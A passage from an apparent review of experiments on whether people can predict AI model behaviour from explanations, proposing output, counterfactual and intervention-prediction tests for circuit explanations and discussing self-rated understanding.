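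The other results are no better evidence that explanations fail. The composite gained 7.36 points on the counterfactual test, but the true effect could be anywhere from −2 to 17 points, and 17 would be a big improvement. Hase and Bansal advise caution because their intervals are so wide. We also can't infer much from the composite about combining a graph with a narrative, because the composite's parts gave different information about the model, whereas a combined circuit explanation gives the same information in two forms.

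Prototypes seemed to help in the counterfactual test but not in the forward test. Hase and Bansal suggest that these explanations may be useful only when shown next to the input in question. Some students also said that in the later rounds they had trouble remembering what they had learned from the examples, so the forward test partly tested memory.

Another limit is that readers who know what was enough to produce an output cannot infer from that what the model will do without it. This affected one of the questions that students found hard. The model had classified "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive, and Anchor's explanation was the single word "bittersweet". The edited sentence had "teary" in its place, along with two other changes, and the model classified it as negative. Only 7 of 13 responses were correct after students had seen explanations of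 various kinds. Anchor's rule could not have helped, because it applied only to sentences containing "bittersweet".

### Letting readers experiment with the model

Perhaps Hase and Bansal's students had too little experience of the models. In *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021) gave 173 online workers much more experience and asked them to predict whether a model would classify a hotel review as genuine or fake. People are only about 60% accurate at detecting fake reviews, so the workers had few useful preconceptions. The models were right almost 90% of the time.

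In the training phase, participants guessed the model's output for a review, then saw the answer and, in most groups, an explanation that highlighted important words. They then had up to three minutes to edit the review to make the model less confident in its original answer. The output, confidence and highlighting updated as they typed. They could rephrase the review or remove incidental details, but could not change what it conveyed about the stay. A test review followed every two training reviews and worked the same way, but without an explanation. Alternating the phases reduced the effect of forgetting.

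By the end of the 90-minute session, the average participant had seen the model's responses to about 225 different texts but could still barely predict them. For a linear model, which adds up a weight for each word, participants' accuracy was 53.1% without explanations and 54.5% with them. For BERT, a neural network, it was 57.1% without explanations and between 55.7% and 60.5% with them, depending on the kind of explanation. None of the explanations made a significant difference to accuracy.

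The linear result is more surprising, because many researchers regard linear models as understandable by design. Here the explanation accurately showed how much each word counted. But a reader who knows that "my" and "family" point towards "fake" still has to weigh them against all the other words in the review, and a simple rule for combining words is not much use when there are too many to combine. The same paper cites an experiment on models of property prices in which people could simulate a linear model with two features but not one with eight.

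One type of explanation helped participants edit reviews to change BERT's output. Participants who saw the words that mattered to a linear model trained to imitate BERT, including the 20 strongest words for each class, flipped BERT's output on test reviews 31.6% of the time, compared with 12.4% for those without explanations. LIME's highlighting did not help. Editing and prediction gave different results because a person can flip an output by finding a few influential words, but predicting it requires some idea of how all the words add up.

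Arora, Pruthi and colleagues recommend editing tasks because these can distinguish between explanations when prediction tasks cannot. That is a good reason to include an editing task, but it doesn't make editing a better measure of understanding overall, because participants could have memorised a few words from the list and inserted or deleted them wherever possible. Around a fifth of their edits used words from the list.

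### Rules, weights and memory

Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *Rules or Weights?*, compared two explanation formats. They trained small neural networks to classify wines as high or low quality and mushrooms as edible or poisonous, using six attributes such as alcohol content or height. Each participant saw an approximation of the network either as rules, in a decision tree that a person follows from one threshold to the next, or as weights, which a person multiplies by the attributes and adds up. Each approximation agreed with the network on 90% of the test items.

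The researchers recruited 340 people online, after excluding another 300 who failed questions about the interface and explanations. Participants made 40 predictions and learned after each one what the network had done. They then made 40 edits, each changing one attribute to try to flip the network's output. The explanation was visible on only some trials, and participants had to rely on memory for the rest.

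For mushrooms, participants in the rules group predicted 78.7% of outputs correctly when they could see the tree and 63.9% when they could not. For wines, the figures were 74.8% and 63.9%. In the weights group, hiding the explanation made no significant difference. Hiding the explanations therefore changed which group predicted more accurately. The rules group scored higher for mushrooms when the explanations were visible (78.7% to 65.6%), but the weights group scored higher for wines when they were hidden (72.3% to 63.9%).

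An earlier round of interviews with 24 students suggests why. People using weights often remembered only which attributes mattered most and in which direction, and this was enough for a rough prediction. People using the tree had to recall the right attributes and thresholds in the right order. One student used the wrong threshold, comparing a value with 0.56 instead of 0.72.

Something similar could happen with circuits. Readers might easily trace the arrows on a graph in front of them but remember the gist of a narrative better. An experiment that tested readers only with the explanation in view, or only from memory, could then lead researchers to choose the wrong format for the condition it didn't test.

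Participants scored lower on the edits. For wines, those with weights succeeded 43.6% of the time and those with rules 26.8%, while for mushrooms the formats did not differ significantly. Participants with rules tended to make smaller changes, probably because they aimed just past a threshold in the tree. Since the tree only approximated the network, an edit that crossed its threshold could leave the network's output unchanged. Bin Rawshan and colleagues think the tree did not represent the thresholds for wine properly. A participant who understood the tree perfectly could therefore still fail, so the score partly measures how faithfully the explanation represents the network.

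The experiment has two other limits as a model for a circuit test. First, the participants who relied on memory had already studied the explanation, so they don't provide a no-explanation baseline. They could also have learned a lot from the feedback after each prediction. The results therefore show how the formats compare, but not how much either one added. Second, members of the third, "hybrid" group saw either rules or weights on each trial, chosen at random, and never both together, so their results don't show whether a combined format helps.

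### How the questions affect the score

People can often predict a model's outputs from what they know about the world. Baer and colleagues designed a task in which this was impossible. They showed 200 people random-looking curves. A simulated AI had assigned each curve to class A or B depending on whether one short stretch contained a peak or a valley. The rest of the curve had bumps of about the same size. A heatmap highlighted the part that supposedly determined the AI's decision.

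Participants had 20 practice trials with feedback, then 20 test trials without it. The heatmap stayed visible during the test, but it showed only where to look, so participants still had to work out the rule and apply it to the curve.

Baer and colleagues shifted the highlighting for some groups so that it covered only part of the decisive stretch. Accuracy fell as the overlap decreased:

| Overlap with the decisive stretch | Average accuracy (chance = 50%) |
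|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% |
| 85% | 62.5% |
| 70% | 54.4% |
| 55% | 52.5% |

The difference between the top two groups was inconclusive, but the groups with 70% and 55% overlap clearly did worse than the group with perfect explanations. Within the perfect-explanation group, many participants stayed near chance while others scored highly, so the average of 69% describes few of them well. A comparison of circuit formats should therefore report both the average and how many readers reached a high score. Some participants predicted well but named the wrong rule when asked what the AI was using, so correct predictions may not show that a reader understands the rule.

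In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) asked 28 volunteers to predict GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions. The volunteers saw the model's answer to one question and predicted its answer to an edited version, first without and then with GPT-4's explanation of its original answer. Accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, while average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. Hong and Roth conclude that the explanations helped modestly, but with 100 questions for each of seven types of edit, the two-point gain in accuracy could easily be due to chance.

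The differences between the types of edit were far larger. When the edit replaced a word such as "all" with "some", volunteers correctly predicted 82% of the answers before they saw any explanation. When it reversed an assumption behind the question, they predicted only 36%, which is worse than guessing. A test that used only the first kind of edit might leave little room for an explanation to improve scores, while using only the second would make the same readers seem unable to predict the answers. Researchers who compare formats should decide how to choose the edits before they see any results, and give every reader the same ones.

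### From classifiers to circuits

Prediction questions are easy to score, and they suit a comparison of circuit formats because readers of a graph, a narrative or both can answer the same questions. Hong and Roth (2026) argue in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* that prediction provides a common basis for comparing very different kinds of explanation, although they used a language model as the predictor. Because the questions are easy to produce, a prediction test can also include many more of them than a typical transfer test, which makes it more reliable.

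Most of these experiments used models with two possible outputs, but a language model can output any word. Researchers could offer four options, including answers that a reader might choose after misunderstanding the circuit, and count the model's most probable next word as correct. If the explanation only lets readers predict the kind of word, such as a state capital, the question could ask for just that.

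A greater difficulty is that a forward test requires readers to predict outputs for new inputs, while an attribution graph explains only one prompt. In Doshi-Velez and Kim's terms, the graph is a local explanation (the reasons for a specific decision) rather than a global one (general patterns). Hase and Bansal gave students 16 explained examples to generalise from. By Patel and colleagues' estimate, grouping and labelling 16 attribution graphs would take 16 to 32 researcher-hours, and the graphs would cover only one behaviour.

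Counterfactual simulation is a better fit. It needs only one explained prompt per question, and the question is about a variation on that prompt. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, propose a way of deciding which variations are fair. They ask people whether the explanation, together with the original question and answer, implies an answer to the edited question. If it does not, they call the edited question "unsimulatable" and leave it out of the score:

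precision = correct predictions ÷ edited questions that the explanation answers

If an explanation implies answers to 20 of 30 edited questions, and the model gives the implied answer to 15 of those 20, the explanation's precision is 15 ÷ 20, or 75%. A graph and a narrative that make the same claims imply the same answers, so leaving out the other 10 questions gives neither format an advantage. When explanations differ in content, precision seems to conflict with Hase and Bansal's rule that people must answer every question, because an explanation that covers very few questions can have perfect precision.

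The Dallas graph alone doesn't show how the model handles Oakland, so researchers would need to verify a sentence on scope, such as "The model handles other US cities in the same way", and add it to every format.

Researchers still need questions that people cannot answer from general knowledge. Balancing the test between correct and incorrect outputs works poorly here, because a model that nearly always names the right capital makes few errors. Even if researchers found enough errors to fill half the test, readers of every format would probably fail to predict most of them, since nothing in the Dallas graph indicates which cities will cause errors.

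Circuits that produce predictable mistakes would make better test material. Suppose a weaker model is asked for the capital of the state containing a given city, and it identifies the state but then names the state's largest city. If the given city is Buffalo, someone who has read an explanation of this circuit would predict "New York City", while most other people who know geography would predict "Albany". General knowledge alone would usually lead to the wrong prediction, so a correct one is better evidence that the reader used the explanation.

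When a circuit works correctly, unusual edits to the prompt might help separate readers who use the circuit from people who guess from general knowledge. If researchers shorten the Dallas prompt to "Fact: the capital of Dallas is", geography no longer supplies an obvious answer. A reader of the circuit could reason that "Dallas" still activates most of the "Texas" features and "capital" still pushes the model to name a capital, so the output should remain "Austin". People who haven't seen the circuit might also guess "Austin", but they might equally choose "Texas" or "Dallas". Researchers would need to run the model on the shortened prompt first, because removing words could make the model use parts of the network that the original graph does not show.

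## Testing whether readers can predict the effect of changing an internal part

Forward and counterfactual tests vary only the prompt. In an intervention prediction test, readers predict what will happen after a change to the model itself, such as Anthropic's replacement of "Texas" with "California". The correct answer can depend on whether the model memorised "Austin" or reaches it through "Texas", whereas the output for the original prompt is "Austin" either way.

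### Woodward's account of explanation

The philosophical case for such a test comes from the philosopher of science James Woodward. In *Making Things Happen* (2003), he holds that an explanation must show how the outcome would have changed if the factors it cites had been different. He calls this answering "what-if-things-had-been-different questions".

A falling barometer is a good sign that a storm is coming, but it does not explain the storm, because pushing the needle back up by hand would not stop it. Air pressure does help explain the storm, because changing the pressure would change the weather. Woodward defines causes similarly. Roughly, X causes Y if some possible intervention on X would change Y, where an intervention is a change to X that can affect Y only through X. The intervention need not be practical, so the Moon can cause the tides even though nobody can move it.

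Woodward requires a causal relationship to stay the same, or be "invariant", under at least some interventions, but not necessarily all. He considers an explanation better if it answers a wider range of what-if questions. An account of the Dallas circuit can therefore explain the output even if its predictions fail when researchers amplify a feature to fifty times its normal activity. A fair test uses only changes that the explanation can reasonably cover.

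This account covers only explanations, so testing readers requires a further step. If an explanation consists of answers to what-if questions, someone who understands it should be able to give some of those answers. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) apply this idea to neural networks in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* Citing the computer scientist Judea Pearl, they argue that predicting the effect of an intervention is "at the heart of causal understanding".

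Researchers need to leave the test's interventions out of the explanation, just as they need to leave out the inputs used in an output test. Otherwise, a reader who has read about the California swap can answer "Sacramento" from memory.

### What a question has to specify

An intervention question has three components:

- **The part.** This can be one feature, a group of features or several groups at once.
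- **The change.** Researchers can suppress the part, amplify it or replace it with another, and they have to choose how strongly.
- **The outcome.** Readers can predict the model's output or the activity of another part further along the circuit. The question can ask only for the direction of the change, or also for its size.

Changing an internal part is different from editing the prompt. If someone changes "Dallas" to "Oakland" in the prompt, the "Dallas" features switch off, and so do the "Texas" features and the shortcut from "Dallas" to "Austin". If researchers instead replace "Texas" with "California" inside the model, the "Dallas" features stay on and the shortcut still promotes "Austin". The model answers "Sacramento" in both cases, but only the internal change isolates the intermediate step. In Woodward's terms, the prompt edit is not an intervention on "Texas" with respect to the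 output, because it also affects the output through the shortcut, which bypasses "Texas".

The questions below use interventions researchers have carried out. The results for Claude 3.5 Haiku come from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, and those for Llama 3.1 8B come from *ADAG*. In *ADAG*, Arora and colleagues grouped neurons automatically, set one group at a time to zero, and recorded the probabilities of the five most likely next words.

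| Change and outcome | Question | Measured result |
|---|---|---|
| Suppress; downstream parts | In Haiku, researchers suppress the "capital" features. What happens to "say a capital" and to "Texas"? | "Say a capital" weakens; "Texas" is largely unchanged |
| Suppress; output | In Haiku, researchers suppress the "say a capital" features. What kind of word does the model output? | A word that is not a capital |
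| Replace; output | In Haiku, researchers suppress "Texas" and activate "California". What does the model output? | "Sacramento" |
| Suppress; direction and size | In Llama, researchers set the group for Dallas and Texas to zero. "Austin" had a probability of 96.5%. What happens to it? | It falls to 52.7% and is still the top answer |

The second question takes more thought than the first. A reader has to work out that the "Texas" features are still active but little now pushes the model to name a capital, so the model may well output another word connected with Texas. In Llama, setting a similar group to zero made "Texas" the top answer, with a probability of 93.4%.

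Readers could not work out 52.7% from the narrative or from a graph without numbers. A question about the size of an effect should be no more precise than the explanation allows. Here, a tester might ask only whether "Austin" becomes more likely, becomes less likely or stays about as likely as before.

The table includes amplification only as half of a replacement. *ADAG* gives an example of amplification alone, from a different behaviour. When a user complains about the model's "ridiculous advice" and asks what to do with five leftover pills, Llama gives harmful medical advice in 28% of its responses. Doubling the activity of a group of neurons that responds to the word "ridiculous" raised this to 90%, and setting the group's activity to zero lowered it to 12%. A test could describe the group's role and ask readers whether each change would make harmful advice more or less frequent.

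### Predicting the effect of covering part of an image

Zimmermann and colleagues ran the human experiment that comes closest to this test. They used InceptionV1, a network that recognises objects in images, and tested whether pictures of what an internal unit responds to help people predict what will change its activity.

On each trial, participants saw nine reference images for one unit, and two copies of another image that strongly activated it. A square patch, with sides 40% as long as the image's, covered part of each copy. The researchers had placed one patch where it reduced the unit's activity most and the other where it reduced the activity least. Participants had to choose the copy that would activate the unit more strongly, and guessing would be correct 50% of the time. The instructions avoided technical language and said that a machine "favored" certain images.

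Each participant saw one of five kinds of reference:

- **Synthetic:** images generated by a computer to activate the unit as strongly as possible. Many researchers believed that these isolate what causes a unit to respond.
- **Natural:** the photographs that activated the unit most.
- **Mixed:** five natural and four synthetic images.
- **Blurred:** natural photographs, blurred except for the most important patch.
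- **None:** no references, as a baseline.

The researchers recruited 323 crowdworkers and analyzed results from the 250 who passed checks on effort and attention. There were 50 people for each of the four kinds of reference and 50 who saw no reference, and each person completed 18 scored trials. Accuracy was 67 to 68% with synthetic images, 66 to 67% with the other three kinds and 60% with no reference. All four kinds were significantly better than none, but synthetic images were not significantly better than the other three. Lack of effort is unlikely to explain the low scores, because the first two authors took the test and did only 1 to 6 points better.

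Even the gain of about seven points may be partly due to differences in practice and screening. Participants with references had to repeat a block of practice trials, with feedback, until they got every answer right, and the researchers excluded those who needed more than five attempts. Participants without references did not have to meet this standard, because their practice questions had no obvious right answer. The groups with references may therefore have contained better-practised or more careful people.

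Mixing the two kinds of image did not help either, although researchers often look at them together. The mixed group saw nine images in total, the same number as the other groups. Combining a graph with a narrative is different because both describe the same circuit, but this result is a reason not to assume that the combination works better than either one alone.

### Ruling out simple strategies

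People who saw no references still scored 60%, ten points above chance, so they must have had some other basis for their guesses. Zimmermann and colleagues calculated how accurate several simple strategies would be on the same images. One was to choose the copy whose patch hid less of the main object, and another was to choose the copy whose patch covered a plainer area, such as blue sky. Each was right about 63% of the time, three to five points below people who had seen references.

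The 63% score may understate how well the strategy based on the main object works. Three of the researchers each judged which patch hid more of the object, and 63% is the average of their scores. Taking the majority vote of their judgements would have raised the score to about 70%, higher than any group of crowdworkers scored. A score of 67% is therefore weak evidence that a person understands what activates the unit.

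The comparison between groups is better evidence, because people in every group could have used these strategies. A test of circuit explanations needs both checks. Before recruiting anyone, researchers can test how well a few simple rules answer their questions, such as "suppressing anything makes 'Austin' less likely" or "the answer is always the capital of the state named in the question". If one of these rules gets 80% of the answers right, they need different questions.

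Scores also varied between units, with people close to chance on most and very accurate on a few. Accuracy tended to be higher when the two patches had very different effects on the unit. Small effects are hard to predict even for someone with a good idea of what the unit does, so a circuit test should mostly use interventions with large effects and include some that clearly have no effect.

This experiment is only partly an intervention test, because participants predict how changing the input affects an internal unit. In a typical circuit question, they would predict how changing an internal part affects the output. The references also describe a single unit rather than a chain of causes. People who have read a full circuit explanation might do much better.

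### Related tasks with other results

To check the quality of online data, Zimmermann and colleagues also repeated one of their earlier laboratory experiments, this time with 260 crowdworkers. Participants again saw natural or synthetic references, but now chose which of two different photographs would activate the unit more strongly. Accuracy was 84% with natural references and 65% with synthetic ones.

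Natural images were 19 points better for predicting how a unit responds to a new photograph, but no better for predicting the effect of covering part of a photograph. The two experiments differed in other ways, including which units they used, but the results suggest that the best explanation for one kind of prediction may have no advantage for another. If narratives were better than graphs for predicting a model's outputs, researchers would still have to test whether they were also better for predicting the effects of interventions.

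In a more recent study, *From Attribution to Action*, Labarta, Dreyer and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight machine-learning researchers and engineers as they investigated errors in CLIP, a model that matches images with text. In one task, words written across an image misled the model. In the other, the model assigned lower-status jobs when a woman replaced a man in the picture. Participants first saw which internal components had contributed most to each answer. They could then suppress or amplify any component and immediately see the new answer.

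All eight participants moved from inspecting components to testing ideas about what the components did, and six based their trust mainly on how the model responded rather than on how plausible the explanation looked. The controls may have encouraged them to think about circuits in causal terms, although participants had also had more practice by the time they got the controls. All eight corrected both errors, but sometimes without identifying what was wrong or which component was responsible. Because immediate feedback lets people find a fix by trial and error, a test of understanding has to record the prediction before showing the result, which this study did not set out to do.

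### Where the answer key comes from

The easiest way to write an answer key is to read the answers off the graph. A test scored this way would measure how well people read the graph, but predictions made from the graph are often wrong.

Ameisen and colleagues studied how Haiku adds 36 and 59. One group of features responds to the 6 at the end of the first number and another to the 9 at the end of the second. When the researchers suppressed the "6" group, the model answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had added 9 to 9 to get the last digit. When they suppressed the "9" group, it answered 91, although a reader might reasonably have predicted that it would add 6 to 6 and answer 92.

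Labels can mislead readers even about the direction of an effect. One of the groups that Arora and colleagues found in the prompt about pills is labeled "medication safety deflection". Switching it off cut the rate of harmful advice from 28% to zero, while switching off "unsafe pill advice framing" raised the rate to 56%. A reader would expect the opposite in both cases. A language model wrote these labels from data about what the neurons respond to and which words they promote. The labels may describe that data well and still be a poor guide to how a group affects a whole response.

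There are several reasons why a reader's inference from a graph can fail.

The effect of changing a feature depends on the strength of the change. In the made-up example from the first section, "Texas" receives 6 from "Dallas" and 2 from "state". If researchers set "Dallas" to zero, "Texas" still receives 2 and may stay weakly active. If they set "Dallas" to the negative of its normal value, "Texas" receives −6 + 2 = −4 and switches off, because a feature cannot have negative activity. "Suppress" can mean either change. Ameisen and colleagues describe their choice of strengths as somewhat ad hoc and say they often needed negative multiples to change the output meaningfully. In one circuit, setting a group of features to −1 times its normal value had only a minor effect on the output, while −5 had a clear effect.

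The strength of the suppression can reverse the answer to a question, so a question that uses only the word "suppress" has no single correct answer. When Anthropic's researchers set Haiku's "Dallas" features to a negative multiple, the model named other states' capitals. When Arora and colleagues set Llama's group for Dallas and Texas to zero, "Austin" was still the top answer. The models and the groups also differ, so strength may not be the only reason for the different results.

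**Other parts may compensate.** Woodward's account works best for systems in which changing one mechanism leaves the others working as before, a property he calls modularity. Neural networks may lack this property. Ameisen and colleagues point out that inactive parts of the model could switch on after an intervention and dampen its effect. Readers could not foresee this from an attribution graph, which normally shows only active features. In Llama, setting most groups to zero barely changed the answer to the Dallas question. Other parts may have compensated, or those groups may never have mattered much.

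Attribution graphs are incomplete. They treat the model's attention patterns, which control how information moves from one word to another, as fixed. They also contain "error nodes" for activity that the substitute network fails to reproduce. Ameisen and colleagues describe a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The graph shows that the model picked "B" because a feature marked B as the correct option, but not how the model identified 1945 as the correct answer. A reader could not predict the effect of interfering with that missing step.

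Ameisen and colleagues made the same changes in the substitute network and in the real model and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects pointed in much the same direction, with a similarity of about 0.8 out of 1. The match became much worse over further layers as errors built up. Answers based on the graph are therefore most likely to be wrong when the question is about the output.

Questions about neighbouring parts have the opposite problem. If researchers hold attention fixed during the intervention, the method nearly guarantees that suppressing a feature will weaken the next feature along an arrow, so running the model reveals little beyond what the graph already shows. The informative questions are about effects two or more steps away.

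Birardi and Paulo's results give some idea of how often a sensible prediction fails. They tried to change Gemma-2-2B's answer from one state's capital to another's by suppressing the first state's features and amplifying the second's. Although they chose the best combination of features for each pair and searched for a better strength when the default failed, the model named the intended capital in only 72.8% of 2,450 swaps. Swapping random features worked in only 0.7% of cases, so the features clearly matter. But a reader who always predicted success would be wrong more than a quarter of the time, and about four times in five on questions about a painter's first name, where only 18.9% of swaps worked.

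The key therefore has to come from running the model:

1. Researchers write down the exact change, including its strength, the layers where they apply it and whether attention can respond.
2. They run the model at several strengths and keep the questions whose answer stays the same over a reasonable range.
3. People who know the field, but have not seen the results, work out what the explanation implies for each question.
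4. The researchers compare the two sets of answers.

Researchers comparing explanation formats can leave out questions on which the explanation and the model disagree, but this makes the explanation look more accurate than it is. To measure how well people can predict the real model, researchers should keep those questions, score answers against the model's behaviour, and report separately how often the explanation implied the correct answer.

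### Can readers pass by following the arrows?

Intervention questions may test only whether people can trace lines on a diagram. A reader could answer the first question in the table correctly without knowing what any of the labels mean, by assuming that suppressing a box weakens every box its arrows lead to and leaves everything else the same. The diagram has an arrow from "capital" to "say a capital" and none from "capital" to "Texas", so the reader would predict that suppressing "capital" weakens "say a capital" and doesn't change "Texas".

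The second and third questions are harder to answer with this rule. In the second, the rule implies that "Austin" becomes less likely but not what kind of word replaces it. In the third, it doesn't apply to "California", which is not on the graph. To answer these questions, the reader has to understand that the "Texas" box represents the state in question and that the rest of the circuit will produce the capital of whatever state is there. The rule does give the right direction for the fourth question, so that question has the same weakness as the first.

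To measure how well people can answer questions just by following the arrows, researchers can show some participants the same graph with letters in place of the labels. If these participants score 80% on a question about which boxes weaken, and readers of the real graph score 82%, people can answer the question with little understanding of what the circuit does. Readers of the real graph should do much better than the letter group on a question about the kind of word the model will output.

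Tracing a change through a system is part of understanding it, as in Mayer's idea of a mental model. Someone who can do this after the graph is taken away has learned more than how to read a diagram. The objection is more serious when comparing formats, because graph readers have the arrows drawn for them. Researchers could include some tracing questions in a test if they report those scores separately from scores on questions that require the labels.

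The no-explanation baseline also needs more care here than in a test of outputs. People who have never seen the explanation can learn from a question about "the 'Texas' features" that the model has an internal step for Texas, and many of them could work out the rest. If they are told that researchers replaced those features with "California" ones, "Sacramento" is an easy guess. The baseline group has to answer exactly the same questions as everyone else, so that its score includes what people can infer from the wording. Where that score is already high, researchers can look for changes with less obvious results. In Llama, for instance, setting one group in the circuit to zero raised the probability of "Austin" from 96.5% to 98.4%, because that group had been suppressing the names of southern capitals. The effect is too small to make a good question, but readers who assume that removing part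 of the circuit always makes the answer less likely would wrongly predict a larger effect of the same kind.

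## Readers' own ratings and their success at practical tasks

Every test described so far needs questions, an answer key and a baseline, and writing the key for a circuit often requires new experiments on the model. Researchers could avoid this work by asking readers whether they understand the explanation, or by giving them a practical task and seeing whether the explanation helps.

### Asking readers

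A rating takes a few seconds, needs no answer key, and works equally well for a graph, a narrative or both. Only readers know where they got lost. Ratings may also predict whether people will use an explanation. An engineer who can't stand graphs won't open them, even if they might have learned a lot from them. Even Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, accept that trust and preference may predict whether people intend to pay attention to an AI system and its explanations.

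Robert Hoffman and colleagues presented one established questionnaire, the Explanation Satisfaction Scale, in *Metrics for Explainable AI* (2018). They define satisfaction as "the degree to which users feel that they understand" the system, so the scale is meant to measure a feeling. They wrote statements for users to agree or disagree with, based on seven attributes of explanations from psychological research: understandability, satisfaction, sufficient detail, completeness, usefulness, accuracy and trustworthiness.

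*Explainable AI for Well-Being Prediction From Lifestyle Data*, a comparison of several ways of presenting explanations, used eight such statements and averaged the answers. With this averaging, a reader who finds a narrative clear but suspects it is wrong may get the same score as one who trusts it but cannot follow it.

The study reports a Cronbach's alpha of 0.91, a measure of how closely people's answers to different statements correlate. Eight statements with an average correlation of about 0.56 would produce that value. A value this high means the statements measure something in common, but that could be how much people like the explanation rather than how well they understand it.

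Ratings also depend on things outside the explanation. The well-being study adjusted its analysis for the error in each prediction, because people may react differently to an explanation when they think the output is wrong. Readers might similarly rate a circuit that produces "Oklahoma City" lower than one that produces "Austin", so each format needs to cover the same circuits.

In *Examining the effect of explanation on satisfaction and trust*, 80 people rated an AI diagnostic system at several points in a scenario. Those who saw explanations of individual decisions gave higher ratings than a control group, but those who saw only a general explanation at the start did not. The study concludes that satisfaction ratings reflect the immediate situation rather than people's overall understanding of the system. That conclusion assumes that the general explanation taught people something. If it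 didn't, they understood the system no better than the control group did, and their equal ratings were accurate.

### The illusion of explanatory depth

In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil described a form of overconfidence they called the illusion of explanatory depth. People rated their understanding of various devices and phenomena, then lowered their ratings after they had to explain them or apply their knowledge. *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (Chromik, Eiband and colleagues, 2021) says the illusion is stronger for causal systems, such as bicycles and tides, than for facts, procedures or the plots of films. It's harder to check whether you know how a bicycle works than whether you know the capital of Texas.

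Researchers have suggested four causes for people overestimating their understanding, and all of them could affect someone reading about a circuit. People overestimate how much they will remember of what they have seen, an easy mistake while a graph is on the screen. They mistake knowing the names of parts for knowing how the parts work, and every box in a circuit graph has a name. They don't know what a complete explanation would contain. Most people also rarely have to explain complex systems.

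Chromik and colleagues tested whether explanations of AI produce the same illusion. Participants played private lenders, and a model predicted the risk that each borrower would miss a payment. The model was a random forest, which combined the votes of 100 decision trees. Participants explored a table of loan requests in which coloured cells showed how much each fact about a borrower had moved the prediction up or down from the average. They could also invent a request and see what the model predicted.

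Participants rated their understanding from 1 to 7 at each stage. The researchers defined three points on the scale so that people would use it consistently. A 1 meant knowing what information the model used, a 4 meant knowing which kinds of information mattered more, and a 7 meant knowing the effect of particular values and how they interacted. Of the participants, 107 worked alone online, and another 40 worked with a moderator on a video call and skipped the first stage.

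| After this stage | Average rating, online | Average rating, with moderator |
|---|---|---|
| Studying predictions without explanations | 4.33 | n/a |
| Exploring the explanations | 4.75 | 4.60 |
| Writing down how the model works | 4.61 | 3.95 |
| Answering eight prediction questions | 4.63 | 4.10 |
| Seeing their results | 3.64 | 3.73 |

The explanations significantly raised the online group's self-ratings, but after seeing their results, these participants rated themselves lower than they had before seeing any explanations. On average, they answered 2.66 of the eight questions correctly, and the moderated group answered 2.85. Guessing would give about 1.9 correct answers, since six questions had five options and two had three.

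Taking the test did not significantly lower the ratings in either group, but seeing the results did, so people can evidently fail a test of understanding without noticing. Writing an explanation significantly lowered ratings only in the moderated group, which spent about 11 minutes on it, while the online group spent less than seven.

How much readers overrated themselves at first is less clear. People who score low may get discouraged and then rate themselves too harshly. And someone could correctly rate themselves a 4, meaning they knew which facts mattered most, and still have trouble choosing the right one of five risk ranges.

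A circuit study could ask readers to write down the mechanism before they rate their understanding. Braumann, van Wermeskerken and colleagues (2024), in *Causal diagramming to improve students' monitoring accuracy and text comprehension*, build on earlier findings that students judge their comprehension of a text somewhat more accurately after completing a causal diagram of it. They gave secondary school students a correct diagram to compare with their own, and told some of them to score their work against it. In experiments with 98 and 177 students, the scoring instructions improved neither the students' judgements nor their comprehension, perhaps because students compared the diagrams without being told to.

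### Whether the better explanation gets the higher rating

Readers' ratings can be used to compare formats only if the format people understand better gets the higher average rating. Each reader's rating doesn't have to match that reader's score, because random assignment should roughly even out differences in modesty between groups.

In *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) asked 189 online participants to choose the best age for hypothetical people to start claiming US Social Security, the public pension. Participants practised on ten cases and saw the best answer after each one. A third also received informative explanations, such as that a person with a long lifespan should claim later to get higher monthly payments. Another third received "placebic" explanations, which sound explanatory but add no information, such as "Filing at 70 produces the most benefits in the long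 run for this individual." The rest received no explanation.

Participants who had received informative explanations had an average error of 2.52 years on ten new cases without help, compared with 3.05 for those who had received empty explanations and 2.87 for those who had received none. The informative explanations were significantly better than the empty ones. Their advantage over no explanation was significant when measured by the bonuses participants earned, but not when measured by error.

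The two groups that received explanations were about equally satisfied with the AI agent that provided them. Shymanski and colleagues conclude that satisfaction ratings cannot replace a test. The evidence supports this well for ratings of liking, such as "I enjoyed the AI agent", but less clearly for ratings of perceived understanding. The informative explanations scored somewhat higher on statements such as "The agent's explanations helped me understand the scenarios better". This difference was not statistically significant, but it was large enough that the researchers could not call the groups equal.

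Participants who rated the explanations as more helpful tended to make smaller errors (*r* = −0.32), a correlation that accounts for about 10% of the variation between people. This may overstate how well people can judge their understanding, because participants saw their error and bonus after every test case and gave their ratings afterwards. Some may have rated the explanations highly because they had scored well.

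Rong and colleagues found a similar gap in the wider literature. The explanations they reviewed improved people's subjective understanding but had mixed effects on objective measures. Higher ratings are therefore weak evidence that readers will do better on those measures.

### Adding text to a visualisation

*Can AI Help Explain AI?* (Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel, 2026) is the closest recent study to a comparison of a graph with a combined format, but it collected only ratings. In the study, 128 people saw seven visualisations of how AI models make predictions, each once alone and once beside an explanation written by GPT-5.6 Sol, a language model from OpenAI. They then rated their agreement with the statement "I understand how the model works" from 1 to 5.

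The text raised the average rating from 3.61 to 3.96. Ratings rose for all seven visualisations, and the gains were larger among people who used explanation tools less often. Trust in the model's predictions rose from 3.76 to 4.01. The effect on ratings seems reliable. The effect was about the same among the 75 participants who passed all the attention checks, and an earlier study of 63 people that used text from an older model, GPT-4o, found a gain of 0.43 in perceived understanding.

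The study did not measure whether participants could answer questions about the models, find errors, or tell when to rely on a prediction. Truss and colleagues acknowledge that the text may have improved people's understanding or only made them think they understood, and they recommend comprehension checks and error-detection tasks, especially for high-stakes uses.

The study also cannot separate the effect of format from that of content, because the researchers gave the language model background information about each task, and the text therefore contained facts that were not in the picture. For example, one visualisation was a heatmap of a circuit board that marked a suspected defect. The accompanying text mentioned that such heatmaps had raised inspectors' detection of defects from 82% to 93% in an earlier study. That information may well make people trust the model more without explaining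 how it works.

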